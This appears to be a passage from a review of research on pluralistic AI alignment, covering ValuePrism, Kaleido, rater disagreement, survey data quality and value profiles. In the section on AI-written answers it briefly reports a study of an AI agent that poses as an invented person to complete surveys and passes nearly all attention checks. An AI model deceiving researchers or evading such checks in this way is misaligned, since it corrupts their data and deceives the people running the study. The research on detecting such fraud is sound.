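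Individual workers approved 97% of the considerations and 95% of the valences. If each worker rejected 3% of the considerations at random, all three would approve 0.97³ ≈ 91%, which is the published figure. Fleiss' kappa was therefore very low, at 0.04 for the considerations and 0.12 for the valences. Sorensen and colleagues reply that kappa is often low when nearly all the answers are the same, and that the raw agreement is high. This is a fair defence of the overall approval rate, but the workers hardly ever rejected the same considerations, so the check is little help in finding the bad ones. With a kappa of 0.04, when one worker rejected a consideration, the chance that another also rejected it was only about 7%, compared with 3% overall.

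Generating the dataset cost $1,043.80, while checking a tenth of it cost $4,680. Sorensen and colleagues say that paying people to write a dataset of this size would have been too expensive. In their experience, they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but GPT-4's lists often included more considerations.

### Whether the values are diverse

In the second check, Sorensen and colleagues examined whose values GPT-4 had listed. They recruited 613 people in the United States through CloudResearch, which can target particular demographic groups. This time, the raters said whether they personally agreed with a consideration. They gave 31,000 judgements on 683 considerations from 100 situations.

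They agreed 81% of the time. Only 8% agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord. The researchers compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two of the 32 tests were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

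The comparison used each group's average agreement, so it doesn't show that ValuePrism represents all these groups equally well. Groups with opposite views can have the same average. For example, if one group accepts 90% of the considerations based on compassion and 70% of those based on self-reliance, and another group does the reverse, both average 80% when there are equal numbers of each kind of consideration.

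Liberals and conservatives differed widely on some individual considerations. For a situation about helping a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when slavery was still legal in the southern states, 16 of 17 liberals but only 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that a duty to protect life applied. For a situation about giving people things for free, 8 of 9 conservatives but only 4 of 16 liberals accepted an objection based on personal responsibility. The researchers picked these examples for their large gaps, and a few such gaps would appear by chance among 683 considerations. Still, a real pattern of this kind would not have shown up in the overall averages.

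Many groups were also too small for a useful comparison. The published tables include 14 people aged 65 or over, three Hindus and two Muslims. The tables for age, gender and politics each add up to only 468 people, so the group comparisons may not cover everyone recruited.

A harder problem is that people can approve everything on a list that omits their own view. In the first check, workers suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35% of the time, and to do so they had to tick an extra box and write an explanation. In the second, raters were asked on a separate screen whether they had a perspective that the list left out, and 30% of the answers indicated that they did.

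Sorensen and colleagues expected a higher figure from the more personal question. They note that many of these answers were just "Yes" or, like "do what is correct", did not fit the three categories. The true rate of missing perspectives is therefore probably well below 30%, but the 0.35% is not good evidence that the lists are nearly complete. The researchers treat the answers that did not fit as a sign of weakness in the framework.

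The valences give another reason to distinguish approving an answer from giving one's own. Those from Kaleido, a smaller model trained on the data, differed from GPT-4's about 19% of the time. Yet workers who checked both models' valences rejected only 8% of Kaleido's and 7% of GPT-4's. If the models differed as often on the 700 considerations checked, workers must sometimes have accepted two different valences for the same consideration. They may have found both reasonable, or gone along with a plausible suggestion, as Munir and colleagues found people tend to do.

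Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's lists may favour the values of majority groups, and that people outside the United States might have judged them differently. They do not claim that the dataset is comprehensive. To test its breadth, they looked for 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found all except protection from interference with privacy, although a "right to privacy" does appear in one of their own sample entries. This is good evidence that the dataset covers widely recognised rights, but weaker evidence that it covers values that are important to a minority and absent from international declarations.

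### Kaleido: from a list to a judgement

Kaleido comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It can suggest considerations for a new situation, score their relevance, estimate their valence and write explanations. To produce a list, the full system generates 100 candidates and removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones. In a comparison on 200 situations, people preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's 58% of the time. Length probably helped, since those lists averaged 8.3 items to GPT-4's 7.0, and people preferred a version that listed only five just 39% of the time.

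The system can also combine its list into an overall judgement of an action *a*:

V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

Here R is the relevance of each consideration *v*, V(v | a) is its valence, and the sum runs over the whole list. The valence consists of three probabilities, for "supports", "either" and "opposes". The following invented scores are for the lie that protects a friend's feelings.

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Either | Opposes |
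|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The total for "supports" is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.685. The totals for "either" and "opposes" are 0.21 and 0.805. Rescaled to add up to 1, the three totals become 40% supports, 12% either and 47% opposes. A user who cares only about honesty can give the friend's well-being a weight of zero, which changes the result to 5%, 10% and 85%.

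Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It is 1.41 bits for the mixed result and 0.75 for honesty alone, and with three options it cannot exceed 1.58. Sorensen and colleagues expected high entropy to indicate that people would reach different decisions depending on which value they put first. On two existing collections, Kaleido's entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous or controversial situations, which makes high entropy a plausible sign of controversy. In one of these collections, however, the controversy labels came from crowdworkers guessing what share of people would agree with a judgement, so that test did not compare entropy with measured disagreement.

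The relevance scores are a weak point. Kaleido learned them by distinguishing considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation from those it had listed for other situations. The score therefore predicts what GPT-4 would mention, which may differ from what people consider relevant. To compare the two, Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 human judgements on each of about 700 considerations. The correlation between Kaleido's score and the share of people who called a consideration relevant was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the model's size, so the scores account for only 6% to 10% of the variation in that share. The test was hard, though, because all the considerations came from GPT-4's own lists. The published agreement figures imply that people called about 94% of them relevant, which left little variation to predict.

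The sum can also count one consideration several times. For stealing candy from a baby, Kaleido listed the value of respect for others' property, the baby's right to its property, and a duty to respect others' property. The system removes duplicates only within each category, so all three remain. The repetition doesn't change the verdict here, but it could in a closer case.

The training data have the same problem. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found at least one redundant perspective in 16,123 of 31,028 ValuePrism situations, partly because values, rights and duties overlap. The language model they used to identify repetition had matched human labels on about 90% of a small test set, so the exact count is uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

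Kaleido's accuracy at judging right and wrong varied across four collections of moral judgements. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer on two of them, but only one or two points more accurate on the other two. Sorensen and colleagues also wrote ten plainly bad actions, such as genocide, and ten plainly good ones, and Kaleido produced no considerations in favour of the bad actions or against the good ones. They call this limited evidence because there were only 20 cases.

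### How later work uses the labels

Researchers who reuse ValuePrism sometimes overstate how much humans contributed to its labels. Fu and colleagues trained small models to answer a question from several perspectives, and scored them by how many "human reference perspectives" their answers covered. GPT-4 wrote most of these references. For about 3,300 situations with too few distinct perspectives, another language model wrote more, which people then reviewed and lightly edited. A high score therefore shows that a model covers the considerations that other models generated. Fu and colleagues also write that people assessed every perspective in ValuePrism, but the main quality check covered only a tenth of the data.

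Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, use ValuePrism alongside DICES-990 to train models that give reliable probabilities for groups with different values. They sort ValuePrism's duties into three groups by the similarity of GPT-4's explanations, which they call "rater rationales". One group centres on care and solidarity, another on law and protection from harm, and the third on dignity and autonomy. They report that their method preserves minority opinions better than the alternatives on both datasets.

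In DICES-990, "minority" refers to people who judged a reply differently from most other raters, whereas in ValuePrism it refers to the less common valence among GPT-4's labels for a situation. In the speeding example, the duty to protect one's family is the minority because the other two duties oppose the action. Accuracy in predicting that label does not measure whether a system respects people who dissent. Elsewhere, Sorensen and colleagues treat each value as if it were a rater, which has the same limitation.

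Other projects use ValuePrism or Kaleido. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) combines ValuePrism with five other datasets to build a numerical map of values. ValuePrism contributes the most labelled texts, but Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social norms, has nearly twice as many distinct texts. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses Kaleido's valence scores as one measure of how well an answer fits a chosen value, such as care. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses the name VALUEPRISM for a separate benchmark of 50 medical cases.

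Clausen and colleagues object more generally to using machine-written labels to study human morality, because testing language models against text from language models is circular and the labels probably reproduce biases from the training data of the model that wrote them. They find such labels more acceptable for applying clearly stated moral principles than for describing what people think. The objection is strongest when researchers treat ValuePrism as a survey of human values, and weaker when they use it to suggest considerations that people can accept, reject or add to.

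Human labels would also show where people disagree about which values are involved. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, studied arguments that several people had each labelled with the underlying values. One argument was that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One person linked it to universalism, because such a system gives everyone equal opportunities, and another linked it to achievement and personal security. For each of the eight values studied, at least one of four raters differed from the others on 10% to 26% of the arguments. ValuePrism has only GPT-4's answer for each situation, so it cannot show such disagreement.

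*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes a later approach that uses a person's own labels to infer the values that could have led to their judgements, rather than asking a model which values might bear on a situation.

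## Telling differences of view from noise

Two raters can label a comment differently even if they hold the same view of it. One of them may have wavered, clicked without reading, or pasted in a chatbot's answer. A gap between groups can also come from chance in who took part, or from a recruitment method that attracted unusual members of a group. Researchers need to rule out these explanations before they treat disagreement as a difference of view.

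### Chance in small panels

Suppose 40% of people would call a comment toxic, and a developer asks five people chosen at random. The chance that at least three of them say "toxic" is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

so the majority vote comes out on the minority's side about a third of the time, even if all five raters answer carefully and honestly.

The standard error measures how far a panel's share typically falls from the true share. For a true share *p* and *n* raters it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.4:

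| Raters | Standard error | Where a panel of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | One comment in the Kumar ratings |
| 22 | 0.10 | One ethnic group in DICES-350 |
| 104 | 0.05 | All the DICES-350 raters after exclusions |

About 95% of panels fall within two standard errors of the true share, so a panel of 104 raters would usually put it between 30% and 50%, and a panel of 22 between 20% and 60%. When two groups of 22 judge the same conversation, both shares are uncertain, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 29 percentage points. In the DICES conversation about the "lynching tree", the gap between Black and white raters was about 34 points in one paper and 26 in another. Only the larger figure exceeds what chance would usually produce. Even if no groups differed, about 17 of the 350 conversations would have a gap that exceeded this limit.

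The same arithmetic shows why five raters are too few to compare groups. If two women and three men rate the comment that 40% of people find toxic, and gender makes no difference, both women will still disagree with all three men about 6% of the time. A dataset of 100,000 such comments would have roughly 6,000 of these splits.

Combining many items helps, but each extra conversation gives a better picture of the same 22 people without adding anyone else from the group they represent. Pooling can also cancel out differences that point in opposite directions, so Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measure polarisation within each comment before averaging. Their method can find a pattern across a dataset, but it cannot identify which comments divide two groups.

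### Asking the same people twice

A direct way to measure how much raters waver is to give them the same item again after they have had time to forget it, but researchers seldom do this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. In many of those studies, raters saw the repeated items within a single session, when they could still remember their first answers.

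They then had 16 Americans on Prolific label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports a similar test of hate speech labels with 22 speakers of German and English, who saw half of the posts in a different language the second time. The table gives the percentage of matching labels for each study.

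| Task | Two different raters | Same rater, at least two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post hateful? | 64.2% | 74.5% |
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

People changed about a quarter of their answers. Switching languages did not make the hate speech raters less consistent.

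A simple model can estimate how much of the disagreement over hate speech could come from raters' own inconsistency. Suppose each rater has a settled view of every post but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*. Two answers from the same person match if both are slips or neither is, so (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.745, which gives *e* = 0.15. Two people with identical views would then also match 74.5% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, which fits the model if their settled views differ on about 21% of posts. The raw disagreement of 36% would therefore considerably overstate the real differences, but some of it would still reflect them.

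The model wrongly assumes that everyone makes mistakes equally often. When they rated the same posts again, individual hate speech raters repeated between 20% and 92% of their answers. Someone guessing between two options would repeat about half, so the rater at 20% may have mixed them up in one of the sessions. The majority vote of all 22 raters stayed the same on 88.4% of posts, which made it more consistent than most individuals.

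People change their answers mostly in difficult cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, with 82 participants, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time in the three uncontroversial cases and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. Someone who makes the same choice 86% of the time would give the same answer on two random occasions about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), which is similar to the rate for the hate speech raters.

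Carelessness is a poor explanation for these changes, because the same people were almost perfectly consistent in the easy cases and changed their answers more often in cases they found hard. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks explain few of the changes.

People are also inconsistent when they judge chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers tested their models only on choices of "much better". Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar exchanges in which the same PRISM participant had scored both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points.

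Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the others, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will have both a high average and consistent ratings.

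Researchers who repeat only the most disputed items will tend to overestimate how inconsistent raters are, because large disagreements are partly due to chance and chance differences rarely recur. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored a set of texts that included many on which they had differed widely. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either person's old and new scores. The items in *Consistency is Key* also came from disputed material, so its figures may not hold for ordinary text.

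Consistency over time does not prove a difference of values either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive, so both can answer consistently while judging different things. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had hoped that raters would disagree with one another on both subjective and ambiguous items, but repeat their own answers only on the subjective ones. Two experts classified the items by reading them, but their classifications had no significant relationship to the raters' behaviour. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

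Statistical models can at least separate raters' lasting habits from other variation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, each rater's general tendency, and patterns of agreement between particular raters. In its case study, these tendencies and patterns of agreement mattered more than ambiguous items. This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as random error, but the balance could differ in other datasets.

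### Careless raters and sincere dissenters

Plank's idea of human label variation assumes that people usually give their best judgement. Researchers try to ensure this by excluding raters who finish too quickly, give the same answer throughout, or fail attention checks. Each filter can also exclude someone who read everything and holds an unusual view.

Some attention checks have nothing to do with opinion, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on the next line. Others ask a question the researchers consider easy. In the German and English study, the checks were posts written as clear examples of hate speech, and the researchers excluded 6 of 28 people who did not label every one of them hateful. A careful reader with a very narrow idea of hate speech would have failed too. These exclusions made little difference to the agreement figures.

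Aroyo and colleagues removed DICES raters who had given every conversation the same label. In an invented example with 100 raters, 5 click "safe" without reading, 10 sincerely consider every reply safe, and the other 85 call 40% of replies unsafe. The same rule would wrongly remove the 10 sincere raters along with the 5 who didn't read.

| Who stays in | Share of labels that are "unsafe" |
|---|---|
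| Everyone | 34% |
| Only the 95 sincere raters | 36% |
| Only raters who varied their answers | 40% |

The filter removes all the careless raters, but the result is further from the sincere raters' 36% than it would be with everyone included. Asking people twice would not help, because someone who always clicks "safe" gives the same answer both times. Response times are more useful here, and so are written reasons, if the rater wrote them.

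*NUTMEG* (2025) uses a statistical method to estimate how competent each rater is while allowing different groups to have different correct answers, so it does not treat a group as incompetent for consistently disagreeing with the majority. It would probably still give less weight to a person whose views are unusual within their own group.

### Answers written by AI

Chatbots have made all these checks less dependable. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys on its own while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials, according to CloudResearch, a company that supplies survey participants.

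The experiment shows that such fraud is possible but does not show that it is common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that found no such infiltration yet, but two of the study's authors also work for Prolific. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports the psychologist Leib Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and filled in surveys for money.

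Participants who use a chatbot to answer are a more immediate problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant admitted it, both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted text for every open question. Among people who took the basic survey, they suspected 8% of those on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm individual cases, and some of the Mechanical Turk participants who admitted using AI may have been clicking at random, but detection errors alone are very unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

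The suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. A speed filter would therefore have missed most of them. A simple comprehension question worked better, since 67% of them answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

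Many researchers nevertheless rely on speed. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by AI, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

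AI-written answers can both hide and imitate differences of view. In Xu and Malkin's survey, they were more alike than human answers, so they would make a varied population look more uniform. Suspected AI users also differed from other participants on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions, and they were mostly on Mechanical Turk, where participants were younger. A researcher who merged data from the survey's two platforms could mistake the effect of AI use for a difference between generations. It is unclear whether AI chose the suspected users' multiple-choice answers or these participants clicked carelessly themselves.

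People can use AI and still give their own opinion. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) lists advice and translation as uses of AI, as well as handing over the whole task. Someone who has a question translated, for example, may still answer it sincerely.

The danger also depends on when researchers collected the data. The Kumar ratings and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus came from Mechanical Turk but predate ChatGPT. PRISM's participants wrote their answers a year after ChatGPT's release. Xu and Malkin found nobody using an AI agent to complete the survey, but such agents were not yet widely available. When they tested several agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to take part.

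### What each kind of sample can show

Even careful answers from humans describe only the people who gave them. How far researchers can generalise depends on how those people came to take part.

| Sample | Example | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel | OpinionQA | The share of a population that holds an opinion, with a margin of error | People who decline may differ from those who answer |
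| Quota sample | PRISM's US and UK participants | A rough estimate for the population | Volunteers may differ from other people with the same age, sex and ethnicity |
| Balanced pool | DICES-350 | Comparisons between groups, including small ones | The overall result does not describe any real population |
| Open volunteers | Kumar ratings | Patterns among those who took part | Nobody knows whom they represent |

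A balanced pool of raters includes enough members of small groups to compare them, but it distorts the overall result. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population, and 70% of its members call a reply unsafe, compared with 40% of everyone else. In the population, 44% would call the reply unsafe. In a pool drawn half from the group and half from everyone else, 55% would, which changes the majority verdict. Researchers can correct this by weighting each group by its share of the population, if the raters are typical of their groups.

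Recruiting more volunteers does not make a sample representative. Kumar and colleagues had enough raters to bring the standard error of a simple percentage below half a percentage point, but ten times as many volunteers of the same kind would still underrepresent older people.

### Raters from targeted groups

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited raters by identity to find out whether groups often targeted by abuse judge it differently. They formed one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. All were English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35. Someone who was both African American and LGBTQ could join only one pool.

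The raters judged 25,500 news-site comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings. The table shows each pool's odds of giving a more severe answer, relative to the control pool.

| Question | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
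|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Attack on identity | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the control pool called 25% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.04 would raise the LGBTQ pool's share to about 26%. The differences are statistically significant because there are so many ratings, but the test probably exaggerates the certainty. The model estimates only three effects, too few to give each rater a separate baseline, so it treats one strict person's many ratings as if they came from different people.

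Kumar and colleagues had found much higher odds, 1.64, for LGBTQ+ raters. Differences in recruitment and instructions may explain part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues asked raters for their personal opinion, whereas Goyal and colleagues gave theirs a definition of toxicity. Goyal and colleagues' candidates also had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of 50 screening questions, and the recruiting company picked the highest scorers. The screening left out ambiguous examples about the groups in the study, but it still favoured people who shared the researchers' general idea of toxicity.

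Small average differences between pools could hide large differences on individual comments that point in opposite directions. On 12.4% of comments, the African American and control pools' average toxicity scores were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was 12.5%. Chance can produce many such gaps when each pool has only five raters per comment. If 40% of people in both pools would choose "toxic" and the rest "not toxic", the averages would be that far apart about 10% of the time. The gaps also went in both directions about equally often, as they would if they were due to chance. Most comments are less contested than this example, so chance may not explain all the gaps, but the 12.4% doesn't measure how often the groups really differ.

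Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 50% of those with no gap. They take this as a reason to use specialised pools for such comments. But two-thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the identities by design, so 71% is only slightly above the average. Raters may disagree more about these comments whichever pool they belong to.

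Two individual examples are more persuasive, but the researchers chose them from the 100 comments with the largest gaps between the groups. One sarcastic comment suggested that a man was "not brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic and none of the African American raters did. Another comment pointed out that a killer was Black and the victims white. All the African American raters called that one toxic and none of the control raters did. African American raters may plausibly have recognised criticism of a double standard in the first comment and an insinuation in the second. But chance alone would split the groups this completely on about 1 in 600 comments as contested as the earlier example, and the dataset has 25,500 comments.

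Researchers could run a better test on the published data by shuffling the raters among the pools, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with DICES, and counting how many large gaps remain. If the real pools have clearly more large gaps than the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the groups judge some comments differently.

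## What predicts how a person will label

If people's labels reflect settled views, information about a person should help predict how they will label new examples. Sorensen and colleagues tested this in their work on value profiles, using six of the datasets described above. They compared three kinds of information about a rater: demographics, past labels, and a value profile, which is a short text describing the values that seem to underlie those labels.

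### One test for six datasets

The system uses two language models. The encoder reads some of a person's labels and writes a profile of values or beliefs the person may hold; its instructions allow it to speculate. The decoder reads this profile and a new item, and gives a probability for each possible label. Sorensen and colleagues used existing Google models as encoders, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained a smaller one, Gemma 2 9B, as the decoder. For comparison, they trained other decoders that received the person's demographics, the past labels themselves, or nothing about the person.

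They trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half, so no test rater appeared in the training data, and they repeated this with five random splits. They also divided each rater's labels into two parts, one to serve as past labels and the other for the decoder to predict. Raters with fewer than four labels dropped out, and most of the datasets shrank further:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Labels | What the researchers kept |
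|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 77 | 10,000 | 731,000 | One of the 15 Pew polls |
| Kumar ratings | 19,000 | 864 | 37,000 | A random sample of raters, with the five steps merged into two |
| DICES | 990 | 160 | 65,000 | DICES-990 only |
| ValuePrism | 31,000 | 4,500 | 199,000 | Each value, right or duty, treated as a rater |
| Habermas Machine data | 1,100 | 259 | 3,100 | People with at least nine answers |
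| PRISM | 8,000 | 1,400 | 8,000 | The preferred first reply against the runner-up |

Sorensen and colleagues write that they sampled 5,000 Kumar raters, but their table lists 864. The smaller number fits the table's 37,000 labels better, since it works out to about 43 labels per person. With 5,000 raters, the average would be only about 7, fewer than the 20 comments in every Kumar survey.

GPT-4 wrote the ValuePrism labels, so the results for that dataset show how predictably GPT-4 applied a value such as honesty. They are not evidence of how people differ.

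### Usable information

Sorensen and colleagues score the decoder by its loss, which depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the label the person actually chose:

loss = −ln *p*

A probability of 70% gives a loss of 0.36, 60% gives 0.51, and 1% gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Usable information is the amount by which the average loss on held-out labels falls when the decoder receives information about the rater:

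usable information = loss without rater information − loss with it

The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. These are the published results for the Kumar ratings:

| Information about the rater | Loss | Usable information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | – | 70.5% |
| All 18 recorded traits | 0.565 | 0.003 | 70.7% |
| One past label | 0.553 | 0.016 | 71.6% |
| Value profile | 0.509 | 0.060 | 74.8% |
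| Up to 32 past labels | 0.489 | 0.079 | 76.3% |

For the value profile, 0.569 − 0.509 = 0.060, which is 76% of the 0.079 that past labels provide. (Some of the published differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

A loss of 0.569 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.569 ≈ 57% for the right label, and a loss of 0.489 to about 61%. Even with the best information about a rater, most of the uncertainty remains. Some of it probably comes from people's own inconsistency, since the hate speech raters who saw the same posts twice repeated only about three-quarters of their answers.

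The measure of usable information depends on what the decoder can do with the traits it receives. When it received only the importance of religion to the rater, the gain was 0.010 nats. The gain from all 18 traits was about a third of that, even though they include religion. The decoder must have failed to pick out the useful trait from the full list, so a low figure does not prove that the traits contain little information.

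### Past labels against demographics

The table gives the usable information, in nats, for all six datasets.

| Dataset | Demographics | Value profile | Past labels | Profile as a share of past labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Kumar ratings | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | none recorded | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
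| Habermas Machine data | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| PRISM | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

In the four large datasets, a person's past labels were the best predictor, and the profiles kept over 70% of the information in those labels. Demographics added almost nothing for the Kumar ratings and DICES, where a single past label was more useful than all the demographic traits together. Which past labels are used may also matter. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* cites work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which even a few labels on highly controversial texts clearly improved predictions.

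OpinionQA is the exception, as its demographics improved prediction more than eight past answers did (0.117 nats), though less than sixteen did (0.143). Most of this improvement came from politics. Ideology alone gave an improvement of 0.091 nats and party 0.069, compared with 0.022 for religion, 0.004 for race, and 0.002 each for sex, income and education. Someone who says they are conservative has already summarised many of their opinions, so ideology is more like a past answer than like age or sex.

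OpinionQA's larger number of raters may also have helped. The decoder trained on about 5,000 people from OpinionQA but only about 80 from DICES, which is too few to learn how several ethnic groups in two countries differ. The DICES result is therefore weak evidence that demographics don't matter there. But a shortage of raters doesn't explain why sex, race and income predicted very little in OpinionQA.

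The two small datasets are too noisy to support strong conclusions, and Sorensen and colleagues draw theirs from the four large ones. The PRISM profiles seem to hold more than twice as much information as the labels they came from. Although a summary can be easier for a model to use than the raw labels, chance is a more likely explanation here because the margins of error are nearly half the size of the gain.

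### What the profiles capture

A profile's usefulness for prediction depends on the model that writes it. On DICES, predictions based on profiles written by two smaller Gemma models were worse than predictions made with no information about the rater.

To test whether the decoder responds to what a profile means, the researchers took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same item and asked Gemini which profile went with which prediction. In one example, the item was choosing not to get a vaccine. One profile put the collective good first and the other put individual liberty first, and the decoder gave a 92% probability of "moral" for one of them. Gemini matched 80% to 96% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the predictions follow the text in a common-sense way, though the pairs were extreme cases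 and Gemini is from the same model family as the encoder. The test does not show that people would recognise their own values in the profiles, which the researchers leave to future work.

They also used the profiles to sort raters into clusters. From 100 randomly chosen profiles, an algorithm picked the two, four or eight that together best predicted the training raters' labels. It then assigned each new rater to the profile that best fitted their past labels. Unlike many clustering methods, this one works even if no two people have labelled the same item.

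Two clusters captured 60% of the usable rater information in DICES. For OpinionQA, the paper's text gives 51%, but its appendix table gives 56%, which matches the losses printed beside it. One OpinionQA cluster consisted mostly of liberals and the other almost entirely of conservatives, although the encoder's input did not include anyone's politics. In the Kumar ratings, two clusters captured none of the usable rater information, and eight captured 46%.

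In DICES, the clusters don't line up with any recorded demographic trait. One of the two profiles starts with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and the other with "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". The main difference between raters seems to be how readily they call a reply unsafe, much like the rater term in the Rasch model. It is less clear that this is a difference in values, since a careless rater who always clicked "safe" would be put in the tolerant cluster and described as having values they may not hold. The appendix also prints the same profiles for OpinionQA, the Kumar ratings and the Habermas Machine data, apparently by mistake, so readers can't check what the clusters in those datasets mean.

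Sorensen and colleagues used 100 profiles as a simulated population to predict how often two real raters would agree about an item. The predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation in agreement (an R² below 0.2). With about five raters per item, the real agreement figures are very noisy, so the method may be somewhat better than this suggests. For now, it is too imprecise for a developer to use to identify which particular comments will divide people.

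### How a real group difference can predict so little

Many studies find significant differences between groups, but demographics can still be poor predictors of how a person will label. Suppose two equally large groups judge the same kind of disputed comment, and group A calls 45% of the comments toxic while group B calls 35% toxic. The odds ratio is 1.52, about the size that Kumar and colleagues found for past targets of abuse. With one label from each of 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 percentage points, so a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

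Now suppose that half of each group is strict and half is lenient. In group A, strict people call 60% of comments toxic and lenient people 30%. In group B the figures are 50% and 20%. A model that has learned all these percentages would perform as follows:

| Information about the rater | Loss | Usable information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | – | 60% |
| Group | 0.668 | 0.005 | 60% |
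| Group and strictness | 0.619 | 0.054 | 65% |

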